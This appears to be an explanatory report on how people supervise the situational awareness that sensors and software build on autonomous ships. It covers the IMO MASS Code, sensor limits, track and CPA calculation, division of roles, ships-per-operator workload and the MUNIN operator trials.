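# Human supervision of machine-acquired situational awareness on autonomous ships

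## What the ship's sensors gather and why a person still supervises

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Some sail with a crew that leaves part of the work to software. Others carry nobody, and a remote operator runs some or all of their functions from a remote operations centre (ROC), usually on land. In both cases, sensors and software collect most of the information about nearby traffic, the water ahead and the condition of the ship. The account they build and pass to people is called machine-acquired situational awareness.

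The people who receive this account now check only the parts they choose, and they take control when the account is wrong or the machine cannot handle the situation. An officer on a conventional bridge also uses radar and electronic charts but can look out of the window, while an operator ashore has only what the sensors detect and the data link transmits.

### The MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has applied since 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, so its provisions use the word "should". It covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and their remote operations centres, but only where the flag state's maritime administration finds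 that compliance with the existing rules is impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that IMO will consider passenger ships, which the code does not yet cover, as experience with the voluntary version grows.

The roadmap in IMO's press notice *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) schedules development of the mandatory code for 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called these dates unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it.

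An "experience-building phase" is planned between the voluntary and the binding code, in which governments and industry are to report how the Code works in practice. According to IMO, the committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. The committee's next session is due to take up the framework, along with a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, sets the session for 14 to 18 December 2026. It has not yet taken place, so the phase has no agreed framework. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, which bear directly on supervision, to the Code itself, but the committee deferred the proposal to the experience-building phase.

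Press accounts often describe the Code as resting on four degrees of autonomy. Morgan lists them:

- Degree One: seafarers are aboard, and automated systems support their decisions.
- Degree Two: people elsewhere operate the ship, with seafarers still available on board.
- Degree Three: people elsewhere control the ship, and there is no crew.
- Degree Four: the ship's own systems determine its actions.

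The four degrees come from an earlier stage of the work and do not appear in the Code. When the committee began to review its treaties for autonomous ships, IMO (2018) described its definitions of the degrees as preliminary. The review led to a call for a code that was, in IMO's words, "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". The press wording probably comes from there.

The Code instead uses the "mode of operation", which IMO defines as the condition under which a ship's functions are operated: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve or staff a ship, because a degree describes the whole ship, while a mode applies to a function and can change between phases of a voyage. For example, a ship might avoid collisions autonomously in open water and under remote operation near a port. A supervisor therefore can't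 work out what to watch from the label "Degree Three" alone. For each mode, the operator's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remote, which human or software "agent" performs them, who or what supervises, and where each agent is located.

### Keeping a lookout, on the bridge and ashore

The international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG, apply to autonomous ships as they do to all others. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision.

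The officer of the watch scans the horizon by eye and with binoculars, and compares what they see with the radar and the chart. When another vessel approaches, the officer takes its compass bearing several times. If the bearing hardly changes while the distance shrinks, the two vessels are on a collision course. At night, the colours and arrangement of the other vessel's lights show roughly which way it is heading and sometimes what it is doing, since a trawler that is fishing carries different lights from a cargo ship under way. In fog, the officer listens for whistles and bells.

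The officer picks up much of the remaining information without looking for it. The deck's motion shows how the ship is responding to the waves, and a change in vibration can indicate an engine fault or shallow water under the hull. The officer can also smell smoke, feel wind and rain when outside, and notice a small boat from movement at the edge of vision.

An operator ashore gets none of these cues unless the ship has sensors for them and the link has room for the data. The Code provides for some of them to be measured. For ships whose stability control falls under the Code, IMO expects the system to measure the size and acceleration of the ship's motions continuously and to raise an alert when they pass set limits. It also asks that fires be detected and confirmed by independent means. The operator still has to look at a screen or wait for an alert to learn of motion that a person aboard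 would feel.

A remote operator receives even the view out of the window as a data stream, with a frame edge, limited resolution and some delay. When the link loses capacity, high-priority data should take precedence, under a ranking fixed in advance in the ship's operating documents. Whoever draws up that ranking therefore decides which part of the view the operator loses first. Under the Code's general test, the remote station should supply enough accurate data for remote operators to carry out their role effectively.

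### What each sensor contributes

No single sensor replaces the lookout. The usual equipment consists of the following.

| Sensor | What it measures | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and bearing of objects, from the return time of a microwave echo and the direction of the antenna | Darkness, fog, long range; needs no cooperation from the other vessel | Small wooden or plastic boats; objects among steep waves or heavy rain; sectors behind the ship's own masts and cargo; identity |
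| AIS (Automatic Identification System) | Identity, position, course and speed, as another ship broadcasts them by radio | Naming a vessel; showing a turn early; vessels behind a headland | Craft with no transmitter; wrong data at the sender's end; false signals |
| Daylight and thermal cameras | Visible light, or heat | Telling kinds of vessel apart; colours of lights (daylight camera); warm objects at night (thermal camera) | Distance; fog, heavy rain, glare, salt on the lens |
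| Lidar | Distance, from the return time of laser pulses | Exact shape and distance of close objects, such as a quay | Anything far away; fog, rain and spray |
| Microphones | Whistles, bells, engine noise | Fog signals from vessels out of sight | Distance and exact direction; wind and the ship's own noise |
| Satellite positioning | The ship's own position and speed over the ground | Accuracy of some metres almost anywhere | Other vessels; jamming and imitation of its weak signals |

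Several sensors can miss the same object. At night in a choppy sea, a small wooden fishing boat with no AIS transmitter returns only a weak radar echo among the echoes from the waves. It does not appear on AIS, and a daylight camera shows at best a dim light. That leaves the thermal camera, which can detect the boat only on a clear night and at moderate range.

AIS calls for particular caution because it is the easiest source to read and the only one in the table that depends on the other vessel transmitting truthful information. Large ships must carry it, but many small craft are exempt. The VHF data exchange system adds authentication, which should make false signals harder to pass off. IMO expects the rules allowing ships to use it instead of AIS to enter into force on 1 January 2028.

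### From raw signals to a traffic picture

A radar echo is only a patch of reflected energy. Software takes four steps to turn such signals into a traffic picture, a display of other vessels and obstacles with their positions and predicted movements.

The first step is detection, which separates a possible object from the background. For radar, the software compares the strength of each echo with a threshold. A low threshold makes it report many waves as objects, but raising the threshold to exclude them also discards small boats. No setting removes both errors, so someone chooses a balance between them before the ship sails. For camera images, a neural network trained on pictures that people have labelled marks the regions that probably contain a vessel.

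Classification then assigns each object a type, such as cargo ship, sailing boat or buoy. The output is normally a label with a score for how well the image fits that label, based on the training data. Accuracy may be lower in weather or waters that the training images did not include. Under COLREG, a power-driven ship generally keeps out of the way of a sailing vessel or one engaged in fishing, so a wrong label can lead to the wrong manoeuvre even when the object's position is accurate.

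In the third step the software combines the sensors. It converts all measurements to one clock and one map, using the ship's own position and heading, and then has to settle which measurements belong to the same object. If a radar echo and an AIS report lie close together and move alike, it treats them as one vessel. The result is a track, a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. A common way to keep a track up to date is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be by now and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In its simplest form:

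new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the measurement is reliable compared with the prediction, and small when the measurement is noisy. A small K gives a calm, steady track. It also means that when the other vessel turns, the track goes on showing the old course for a while. Errors in matching do a different kind of damage: two boats close together may share one track, or one ship may appear as two. (How a supervisor recognises such faults is a matter for the section on checking the machine's account.)

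The last step is to predict where each tracked vessel will go. The simplest method assumes that the vessel will keep its present course and speed. More complex methods use the shape of the channel, past traffic or the turns expected under COLREG. All of them become less accurate the further ahead they predict, because sensors can detect little of the other vessel's intentions.

### Closest point of approach

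Two figures summarize the prediction for each vessel. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that will separate the two vessels if both keep their course and speed. (Strictly, CPA is the point itself, but mariners also use the term for the distance.) The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is the time left until the vessels reach that point.

Let **r** be the position of the other vessel relative to one's own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own ship, both as vectors on a flat map. Then:

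TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

The dot in the first formula denotes the scalar product of the two vectors, and the bars denote length. A negative TCPA means that the vessels have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, the distance stays constant and TCPA is undefined. When **v** points exactly from the other vessel towards one's own ship, CPA is zero and the bearing never changes, which is what the officer with the compass is looking for.

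Alert systems commonly warn when the predicted closest distance between two ships and the time until they reach it both fall below set limits. Any error in the track affects these predictions, and the formulas assume that neither ship turns or changes speed. The distance is normally calculated between the ships' tracked positions, but a large ship's bow or stern can be well over a hundred metres from its tracked position.

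### Situational awareness and the four parts of a control action

Situational awareness requires more than a list of tracks with their CPAs. The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 described three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The definition in IMO's MASS Code (paragraph I/4.33) follows the same order. It covers the surroundings and the condition of all relevant systems and events in time and space, so it includes a failing cooling pump as well as an approaching ferry.

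The sensors and software do much of the perceiving and projecting, but they are weakest at comprehension. A cluster of slow tracks with safe closest points of approach may be a fishing fleet about to haul its nets across the channel. An experienced officer may recognise this from the season and the hour before any figure on the display indicates danger.

The Code nevertheless applies the term to machines as well as people. Under chapter 16 the navigation system itself should maintain adequate situational awareness wherever the ship's design makes that function autonomous or remote. IMO spells out the expected performance:

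- The system should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, as the ship's operational envelope determines it. The envelope is the description of what the ship can do and within what limits.
- It should continuously analyse the situation, so as to process navigational and environmental elements and predict their future status.
- It should make both the information and the analysis accessible as necessary.
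- It should track progress against the voyage plan and alert the master when circumstances call for a deviation.

The chapter doesn't specify any sensor, detection range or error rate for this, because IMO wanted a code that states goals and stays neutral about technology. The designer and the administration therefore decide what "all information necessary" means for a given ship, and a supervisor needs to know what they decided.

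The Code also divides the work by kind. IMO defines a "control action" (I/4.7) as the acquisition of information, the analysis of information, decision-making, or the implementation of actions. This list closely resembles the scheme in a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens on types and levels of human interaction with automation. Their four functions are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In their scheme, a designer can automate each function to a different level, from none to full. The Code has no such scale and instead calls for a written allocation of tasks.

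Because of the "or" in the definition, software that only gathers and analyses information, without steering the ship, already performs control actions under the Code. On many of these ships, the machine will do nearly all of the first two parts, while people keep some share of the other two. Those people will then base their decisions on an analysis they did not make, from sensors with the gaps shown in the table above. This is the main practical reason IMO expects them to be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions and override it.

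## Dividing the watch between machine and people

Each of the four parts of a control action can go to a person or to software. For collision avoidance in open water, the division might look like this under three different roles:

| Part of the control action | Officer on board with decision support | Remote operator watching continuously | Remote operator on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors, plus the officer's own eyes and ears | Sensors | Sensors |
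| Analysing it | Software; the officer compares the result with the view outside | Software; the operator checks it as the situation develops | Software; the operator checks it only after a call |
| Deciding | Officer, who may accept or reject the software's suggestion | Operator, or software that the operator can stop | Software; the operator may override it |
| Implementing | Officer, or the autopilot on the officer's order | Operator through the data link, or software | Software, until the operator takes control |

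Paragraph II/8.6.2 of the MASS Code covers how the ship's documents should record this division. The description of each mode should include the agents, their supervisors and their locations, as well as the other systems and personnel that take part in a control action. When a remote operator orders a turn, for instance, these include the data link and the steering gear. The record that accompanies the ship's certificate has a form for this information, with a row for each function and mode. One row might show that collision avoidance is autonomous during open-water passage, with navigation software on board as the agent and a remote operator ashore as the supervisor.

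IMO also expects a task allocation summary that extends the division to abnormal situations and emergencies. It should let the administration evaluate the operators' expected workload and the support they get in thinking through problems (annex 1, paragraph 2.4). A summary that covers only normal operation omits the situations in which people will do most of the work.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky*, a conventional vessel with a full crew, shows how much a single entry in such a table can matter. In March 2019 she was crossing an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast in a storm, with more than 1,300 people on board. Her lubricating oil tanks were only 28 to 40% full. As she rolled, the oil sloshed, the sensors registered a loss of oil, and all the engines shut down automatically. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) suggests that a person should perhaps have had a say in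 that decision. The ship needed another 30 to 40 minutes to reach shelter, and getting there would have been worth ruining the engines. The engines might not have run that long without oil, so a veto could have gained the crew little. But the automatic shutdown was there to protect the engines, and its designers had given nobody the task of weighing damage to the engines against danger to the ship.

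### What the people must be able to do

Under II/8.7.1, all onboard crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operation should be able to supervise the system, understand its output, verify its decisions and override it. IMO qualifies verification with "as appropriate", so an operator need not check every small change of course. Someone still has to choose in advance which decisions the operator will check.

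The next paragraph, II/8.7.2, is stricter. Its premise is that operation without any human interaction has limitations, so the people responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. Under II/8.7.4, they should get "ample" time and "sufficient" information to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility, but IMO gives no figure for either. Readiness is hardest to show for an operator with several ships, because someone steering one ship through traffic is poorly prepared to take over another.

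### The officer on board and the continuous remote watch

An officer with decision support can check the software's suggestion against direct observation and can walk to the engine room. A failed data link does not interrupt the watch. This role comes closest to the readiness that II/8.7.2 describes, since the officer is already navigating.

The case against decision support for officers on the bridge is largely about staffing, since every ship needs its own set of watch officers. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (2026), cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Decision support can also cause automation bias, where an officer who has seen many good suggestions may not check the next one carefully.

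A remote operator who watches one ship continuously loses the direct view but keeps a running picture of the traffic. The operator can therefore notice a mistake that raises no alert, and needs little time to get oriented before taking control. This arrangement moves the work ashore but saves little labour, because each ship still needs one person per watch.

It also relies on a kind of attention that people find hard to sustain. Porathe cites work by Endsley and Esin Kiris on how people who monitor well-functioning automation lose situational awareness. They become less vigilant and more complacent, process information passively because they are not controlling anything, and receive different or poorer feedback. An operator's presence at the right screen is therefore weak evidence that the operator is supervising. Under II/14.3, watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive, but IMO prescribes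 no method.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) summarises her argument that automation seems to help most when the workload is light and the task is routine. When something new or rare happens, it may increase the operator's workload, particularly if the operator's current picture of the situation lacks the necessary information. Porathe's concept paper *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) concludes that engineers automate the simpler tasks, while people get the complicated ones suddenly and with full responsibility.

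His example is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automation passed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crew could not make sense of their displays, and 228 people died. Bainbridge's related point, that unused skills fade, applies mainly to training.

### The remote operator on call

The software runs the ship and alerts an on-call operator when it needs help, so one person can cover several ships without watching everything. Porathe argues that such software must never simply hand over the ship. It should always have a plan, and may already be carrying it out when it alerts the operator, who can let it proceed or choose something else. That way, the ship remains under control if the operator is slow to respond or the link drops. Porathe would also leave decisions that must be made within seconds to the software,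 and give operators those that allow roughly one to ten minutes.

The main weakness is that the same software whose account may be wrong has to call the operator. If it has not recognised a problem, it makes no call, and if it has diagnosed the problem wrongly, the operator starts with irrelevant information. Porathe acknowledges both cases. He did a desk study during the pandemic, without interviews or user tests, so his work supports the logic of the arrangement but gives no evidence of how well people perform in it.

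The on-call role only partly fits II/8.7. An operator who receives good information can understand the system's output and override it. Verification is harder because the operator never sees decisions that did not trigger a call. A company relying on the role would need a routine for checking ships that have not issued a call.

Porathe leaves open whether a person or the software should have final authority when the person is about to make a serious mistake, such as a tired operator steering towards a shoal marked on the software's chart. For navigation, IMO gives final authority to people. The means of override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and effective immediately (III/16.5).

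### The shift supervisor and the master

A shift supervisor oversees operators more than ships. The role appears in the plans of MUNIN, an EU-funded research project on unmanned dry bulk carriers that ran from 2012 to 2015. As MacKinnon and colleagues describe it, an operator who receives a critical alert can deal with it alone or ask the supervisor for help. The supervisor then redistributes work among the operators and calls in the centre's captain or engineer if necessary. This makes someone responsible for noticing when an operator has too much to do. But the supervisor knows each ship less well than its operator does, and every consultation takes time. If several ships have trouble at once, the supervisor receives all the requests. The Code does not define such a role, so a company that creates one has to state how the supervisor's authority relates to the master's.

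The master is the one role that IMO does not let a company leave out. Each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene (II/8.7.3). Chapter 14 fills in the conditions:

- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is.
- Several masters may follow one another during a voyage, with only one responsible at any time.
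- At a transfer to or within a centre, the incoming master should have enough time to establish situational awareness and to know the ship and the centre thoroughly.

The master should receive alerts at all times (II/13.3), and navigation software should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval (III/16.4.1).

The Code limits each ship to one master at a time, so other ships, coastguards and the company can all identify one person with overriding authority. But its chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one master may have, and MUNIN planned one captain for 30. Under II/13.4.3, when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. On a plain reading, a master who does that for one ship is no longer available to the other 29.

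### Responsibility without the means to discharge it

In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz, a scholar of international law, separates the master's operational responsibility from legal liability, which the Code does not settle. He argues that the Code always makes someone responsible, but that the company may give that person too little information, time, authority or means of intervention to do the job. He calls this a capability gap and considers it a more precise description of the risk than lawyers' common worry that autonomous ships will leave nobody responsible.

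The argument rests on how many others shape what a master can do. Sensors determine what the system can detect, the interface affects what the operator understands, and the data link determines whether an order arrives in time. The company writes the procedures and the administration approves the whole. A master ashore controls few of these things directly, so the appointment alone proves little. Neves da Luz names four dimensions of real control:

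- The master needs accurate and intelligible information, including the basis on which the software proposes an action. A full reconstruction of the computation is unnecessary if the master can judge whether the output is reliable in the present conditions.
- There has to be a real opportunity to act before delay or the speed of the automation removes it.
- Lines of authority between master, operators, crew and company have to be clear, which becomes harder when one centre serves several ships.
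- Investigators have to be able to reconstruct afterwards what happened and whether anyone could realistically have intervened.

Rescue at sea is his most concrete case. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges flag states to require masters to assist people in danger. A master ashore who learns of people in the water cannot carry out this duty if the ship has no rescue equipment that works without a crew.

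The Code already has provisions on time, information, override and crewless rescue equipment, and Neves da Luz builds the four dimensions from its paragraphs, so a capability gap would partly be a failure to follow it. But the Code is voluntary, and an administration can accept almost any arrangement as giving "ample" time. Neves da Luz's argument is also a reading of a text that has been in effect for only three months, with no casualty or court case to test it against so far. Approvers can use the argument to check paperwork by asking, for each person the documents name as responsible, what screen, time and control would allow that person to act. He would have the experience-building phase test this with competing alerts from several ships and attempted overrides under time pressure.

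### How many ships per operator

The Code's provisions on manning and oversight set no maximum number of ships per operator, but regulate the matter through documents. Every ship has a minimum safe manning document, which lists the people it needs. Under II/5.9.4, a centre that operates several ships should hold one such document for each ship, plus a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Each administration that issued one of the manning documents should approve the plan. Six ships under three flags would therefore need six documents and three approvals of one plan. Without the plan, if each document required one qualified operator, the centre could count the same person for all six ships.

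If an administration approved a centre's operators for one ship, it may have to review the assumptions behind that approval when the company adds a second ship (II/6.4.2). The staffing calculation should also cover degraded states, fallback states and emergencies (II/5.9.6).

Designers looking for a staffing figure have often gone back to MUNIN. In *Control centre for unmanned ships*, Rødseth (2014) assigned every 30 ships five operators with six ships each, one relief operator, one supervisor, one captain and one engineer. He labelled these figures as assumptions. Porathe, who was responsible for the centre's design, describes the final plan as about 100 ships in three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. The two versions agree if the sixth operator in each room is the relief. At six ships each, five active operators per room would cover 90 ships across the three rooms,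 and six would cover 108.

The figure of six ships per operator was based on the operator spending ten minutes of each hour "virtually onboard" each ship, checking key values to stay familiar with it. Six visits fill the hour and leave no time to respond to an alert. Each ship also goes unvisited for 50 minutes at a stretch, during which it would cover ten nautical miles at an assumed 12 knots. Between visits, the operator depends on the software to raise an alert. Porathe applied the figure only to open ocean with very little traffic, and he holds that the number has to vary with traffic, weather, the condition of the ships, and the operator's expertise and workload.

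MUNIN also tested the idea in simulators. MacKinnon and colleagues first gave participants one event on one ship at a time. In May 2015 they added a harder test, with alerts from one or two of six ships in parallel and radio calls as a distraction. The participants generally coped by setting priorities, though the parallel events demanded more of their attention. The researchers nevertheless rated the claim that one operator can manage six ships with two simultaneous events as "inconclusive", because they had analysed only limited data. For the wider claim about six ships they reported that the tests gave no reason to reject it. That is a good deal weaker than showing that six is safe, and the report does not compare six ships with a smaller number. (An experiment in the section on taking control in time compares one ship with three.)

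### Why average workload misleads

A short calculation with assumed inputs shows what a staffing plan can miss. One on-call operator covers six ships. Each ship needs help on average once every five hours (0.2 times an hour), and each call takes 15 minutes (0.25 hours). The calls come at random and independently of one another.

Share of time busy = 6 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.30

The operator is busy for 30% of the time, which looks comfortable. But while the operator deals with one ship, the other five can still call. Together they do so once an hour on average, and the chance that none of them calls within a given quarter of an hour is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. Hence:

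Chance that another ship calls before the first call ends = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

About 22% of calls, more than one in five, see another ship call before they end. The same formulas give the following for other fleet sizes:

| Ships per operator | Time busy | Calls during which another ship calls | Number of such calls in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
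| 2 | 10% | 5% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 0.7 |
| 6 | 30% | 22% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 36% | 8.7 |

When an operator supervises six ships instead of three, the workload doubles but the number of overlapping calls rises more than fourfold, because each added ship brings its own calls, which can overlap with those of every other ship. Average workload doesn't show when the operator is busy, so an operator who is free 70% of the time may still be unavailable when a ship calls.

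In this example, the second ship waits about eight minutes on average if the operator finishes the first call before turning to it. In that time, two ships approaching head-on, each at 12 knots, close the distance between them by about three nautical miles. One MUNIN scenario assumed that an operator could get oriented and take evasive action with the other vessel four miles away, but after the wait about one mile would be left.

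Real conditions can be worse than the formula implies because calls cluster. Fog, a fishing fleet or a satellite fault may affect several ships in the same hour. If each ship's rate doubles to 0.4 calls an hour, the operator is busy 60% of the time and the chance of an overlap rises to 39%. Long calls also make overlaps more likely. During an engine-room fire that occupies the operator for an hour, the chance that another ship calls is 63% even at the original rate. IMO partly allows for clustering in II/13.4.4, under which an abnormal condition that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm.

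An approver should therefore ask for the distribution of calls and their lengths, including the worst hours, and for the name of the person who takes the second ship.

### Arrangements in 2026

When several ships have trouble at once, one answer is to pass responsibility to another remote crew. Krogness reports that this is the approach of SEAMLESS, a research project whose participants include the shipping technology company Kongsberg Maritime and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. In normal operation, its crews ashore see only the most critical information from several ships. When one ship runs into difficulty, the screens change to a full view of that ship. The project demonstrated supervision of several vessels in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. Krogness gives no figures for how long a transfer between crews takes.

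On the assumed figures above, a second crew would cut the share of calls that leave a ship waiting from 22% to about 7%. This assumes that the second crew also has six ships and is busy 30% of the time, so it is unavailable for roughly 30% of the overlapping calls. The estimate again treats calls as independent, which they would not be if a storm hit both fleets. A relief operator with no ships of their own, as in the MUNIN plan, would leave fewer ships waiting. In either case, the person who takes over starts without a picture of the situation, although the Code provides for passing the alerts of selected ships to another workstation (II/13.4.2). Under the Code, control should never be possible from two places at once (III/18.2.5).

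The clearest case today of one person covering several cargo ships is in machinery supervision. The Norwegian operator Massterly runs a remote operations centre for the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two electric vessels of the grocery group ASKO, *Marit* and *Therese*. Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore* reports that the company's shore-based engineer obtained approval for one ship in July 2025 and was covering two by October. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the first trial with all three. Krogness reports that the three ships now sail without a chief engineer on board.

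The companies moved the chief engineer's role first because, as Kongsberg Maritime explained in 2024, the work already consists largely of monitoring automation and control systems. The centre shows an overview of all three ships and, according to MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore*, switches to "high attention mode" for a ship that needs help. The master and navigator stayed on board during the trials, which therefore provide little evidence about whether one person ashore could keep three ships clear of traffic.

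Companies with uncrewed survey and surveillance craft describe wider use. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, writes that a small onshore team at his company, Ocean Infinity, oversees several coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East and intervenes when required. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the survey industry beginning to move from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several. OMS Group, which surveys routes for submarine cables, opened a centre in Singapore in September where certified master mariners work as remote pilots (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, 2026). These industry accounts show what the companies do but contain no data on missed alerts or late interventions.

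The partners in Norway next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. *Marit* still sails with two people on board while it awaits final approval. Under the Code's manning rules, a ship with anyone on board should also have its master on board.

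## Choosing what to examine while the machine watches

An operator who supervises several ships can't read everything they send, so much of the skill lies in deciding what to open. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes the workstation that MUNIN built for the job. It had a dashboard for each of six ships, with nine panels per dashboard, each covering one group of information, such as sailing. A coloured flag summed up each panel: green for normal, yellow for something that needed attention but perhaps no intervention, and red for a critical situation. The operator had 54 flags to watch, with deeper layers of readings under each, plus a sea chart, a weather chart and a display for steering and speed.

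### A procedure for selection

The steps form a loop that the operator repeats throughout the watch.

1. Scan the overview of all ships in a fixed order. The scan should take in the surroundings of each ship, the ship itself and its automation, all of which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) counts as part of monitoring.
2. Look for departures from the plan. A ship may be off its track or slower than ordered, or its software may have changed mode. Something may also be missing, such as a ferry that normally crosses at this hour.
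3. Rank the departures by urgency and consequence.
4. Open the detail for the first item with a definite question in mind, for example whether the other vessel has begun to turn.
5. Return to the overview once the question has an answer. If the answer will take long, ask a colleague to watch the other ships.

Urgency in the third step means the time left before the operator has to act, which is shorter than the time until something happens. Suppose a ferry will pass dangerously close to ship A in 18 minutes. If the operator needs 4 minutes to get oriented and the ship needs 6 to get clear, 8 minutes remain. On ship B, far from land, a cooling pump has failed and the standby pump has started. A second failure would stop the engine, but the ship could drift for hours before reaching any danger. Ship A comes first, even if the alert from ship B arrived earlier. When there isn't time for both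 items, the operator decides by consequence which one to keep and which to hand to someone else.

The fifth step is easy to neglect because a problem on one ship can take up all of an operator's attention. Under IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), written for conventional bridges, one key press should bring back the list of highest-priority alerts. New alerts should also stay visible while the screen shows something else, such as past alerts.

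### Scans, alerts and scheduled checks

Operators who scan for themselves can notice things that nobody programmed the system to report, such as a group of slow boats that looks like a fishing fleet at work. However, they miss whatever changes while they are looking elsewhere, and their scanning depends on alertness. (The section on taking control in time compares monitoring for 5 and 30 minutes.) They can also look at a reading and fail to notice that it has changed, which is called change blindness.

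Alerts cover every ship all the time without fatigue, but they report only conditions that a designer specified and the sensors can detect. For example, a temperature that climbs slowly but stays within its limits triggers no alert. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators of delivery and rescue robots as working in similar ways, either monitoring continuously or responding to alerts. It cites research linking poor interfaces to misallocated attention and poor memory.

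Scheduled checks make the operator examine each ship even when neither the machine nor the operator has noticed a problem, but they can miss events between visits. Under MUNIN's plan of ten minutes per ship every hour, a ten-minute encounter that begins at a random moment has a two-in-three chance of starting and ending between visits. Operators can also fall into reading the same values at each check without thinking about them.

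IMO's *Recommendation on Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* describes an alarm, used on conventional bridges, that monitors bridge activity and alerts the master or another officer if the officer of the watch does not respond. A similar alarm ashore could detect that an operator had fallen asleep, but not that an operator who was awake was examining the wrong ship.

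A centre therefore needs all three methods, but there is little evidence of how well people combine them when supervising several ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which predates the SEAMLESS demonstration in the Oslofjord, found no published case of one operator robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) holds that even one uncrewed vessel is hard to monitor effectively with current interfaces.

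### What the system removes first

Software makes most of the selection before a person sees anything. It discards signals below the detection threshold and may wait for several consistent detections before showing a track. The display may then leave out vessels that are distant or moving away. In MUNIN's design, the ship's controller first tried to correct any value that had crossed a limit, and sent a yellow or red flag only if it could not. A weak data link may further limit the information that reaches the person.

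Operators need these filters, but when a filter hides an object, the operator may have no reason to look for it. In the earlier example of a small wooden fishing boat at night, an officer on the bridge who sees a faint light where the radar shows nothing has a discrepancy to investigate. If the software has discarded the boat's weak echo, the operator ashore sees an empty patch of sea, as expected. No alert sounds and nothing departs from the plan, so the boat never enters the ranking. The selection procedure can't correct this by itself, because it starts from an overview that the software has already filtered.

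The MASS Code's provision that information and analysis should be accessible "as necessary" helps only if the system has hidden the information rather than discarded it, and even then the operator has to think of asking for it. IMO's 2010 standard deals with a similar problem for alerts. If the screen can't show all the alerts that need attention, it should clearly indicate that there are more, and one key press should display them. Chapters 13 and 16 of the MASS Code, on alerts and navigation, contain no such provision for objects missing from the traffic picture.

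A company can partly make up for this with scheduled checks. At fixed times, whatever the traffic picture shows, the operator opens the camera view and the radar picture with as little filtering as the system allows. This helps only if the ship can still send that data and the operator knows which filters remain active.

### The MUNIN operator trials

Man and colleagues tried out the MUNIN workstation over two days with four master mariners and one ship's engineer, who had 3 to 18 years of experience at sea. After about two hours of familiarisation, the participants took the roles of operator, captain and engineer in five scenarios. A project member played the shift supervisor.

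The first two scenarios began with a yellow flag for an engine fault. In the third, another ship broke the collision regulations and the operator received a red flag. In the fourth, heavy weather triggered a yellow flag and then a red one, and the software for finding a new route failed. In the last, the captain steered the ship through a channel to an anchorage and handed it to a crew that had come aboard. The researchers filmed the participants as they thought aloud and interviewed them after each scenario.

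Sometimes no alarm came when one should have. Operators nearly overlooked some alarms that did come, and one participant remarked, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". The video showed one operator missing an alarm while handling several tasks at once with narrowed attention.

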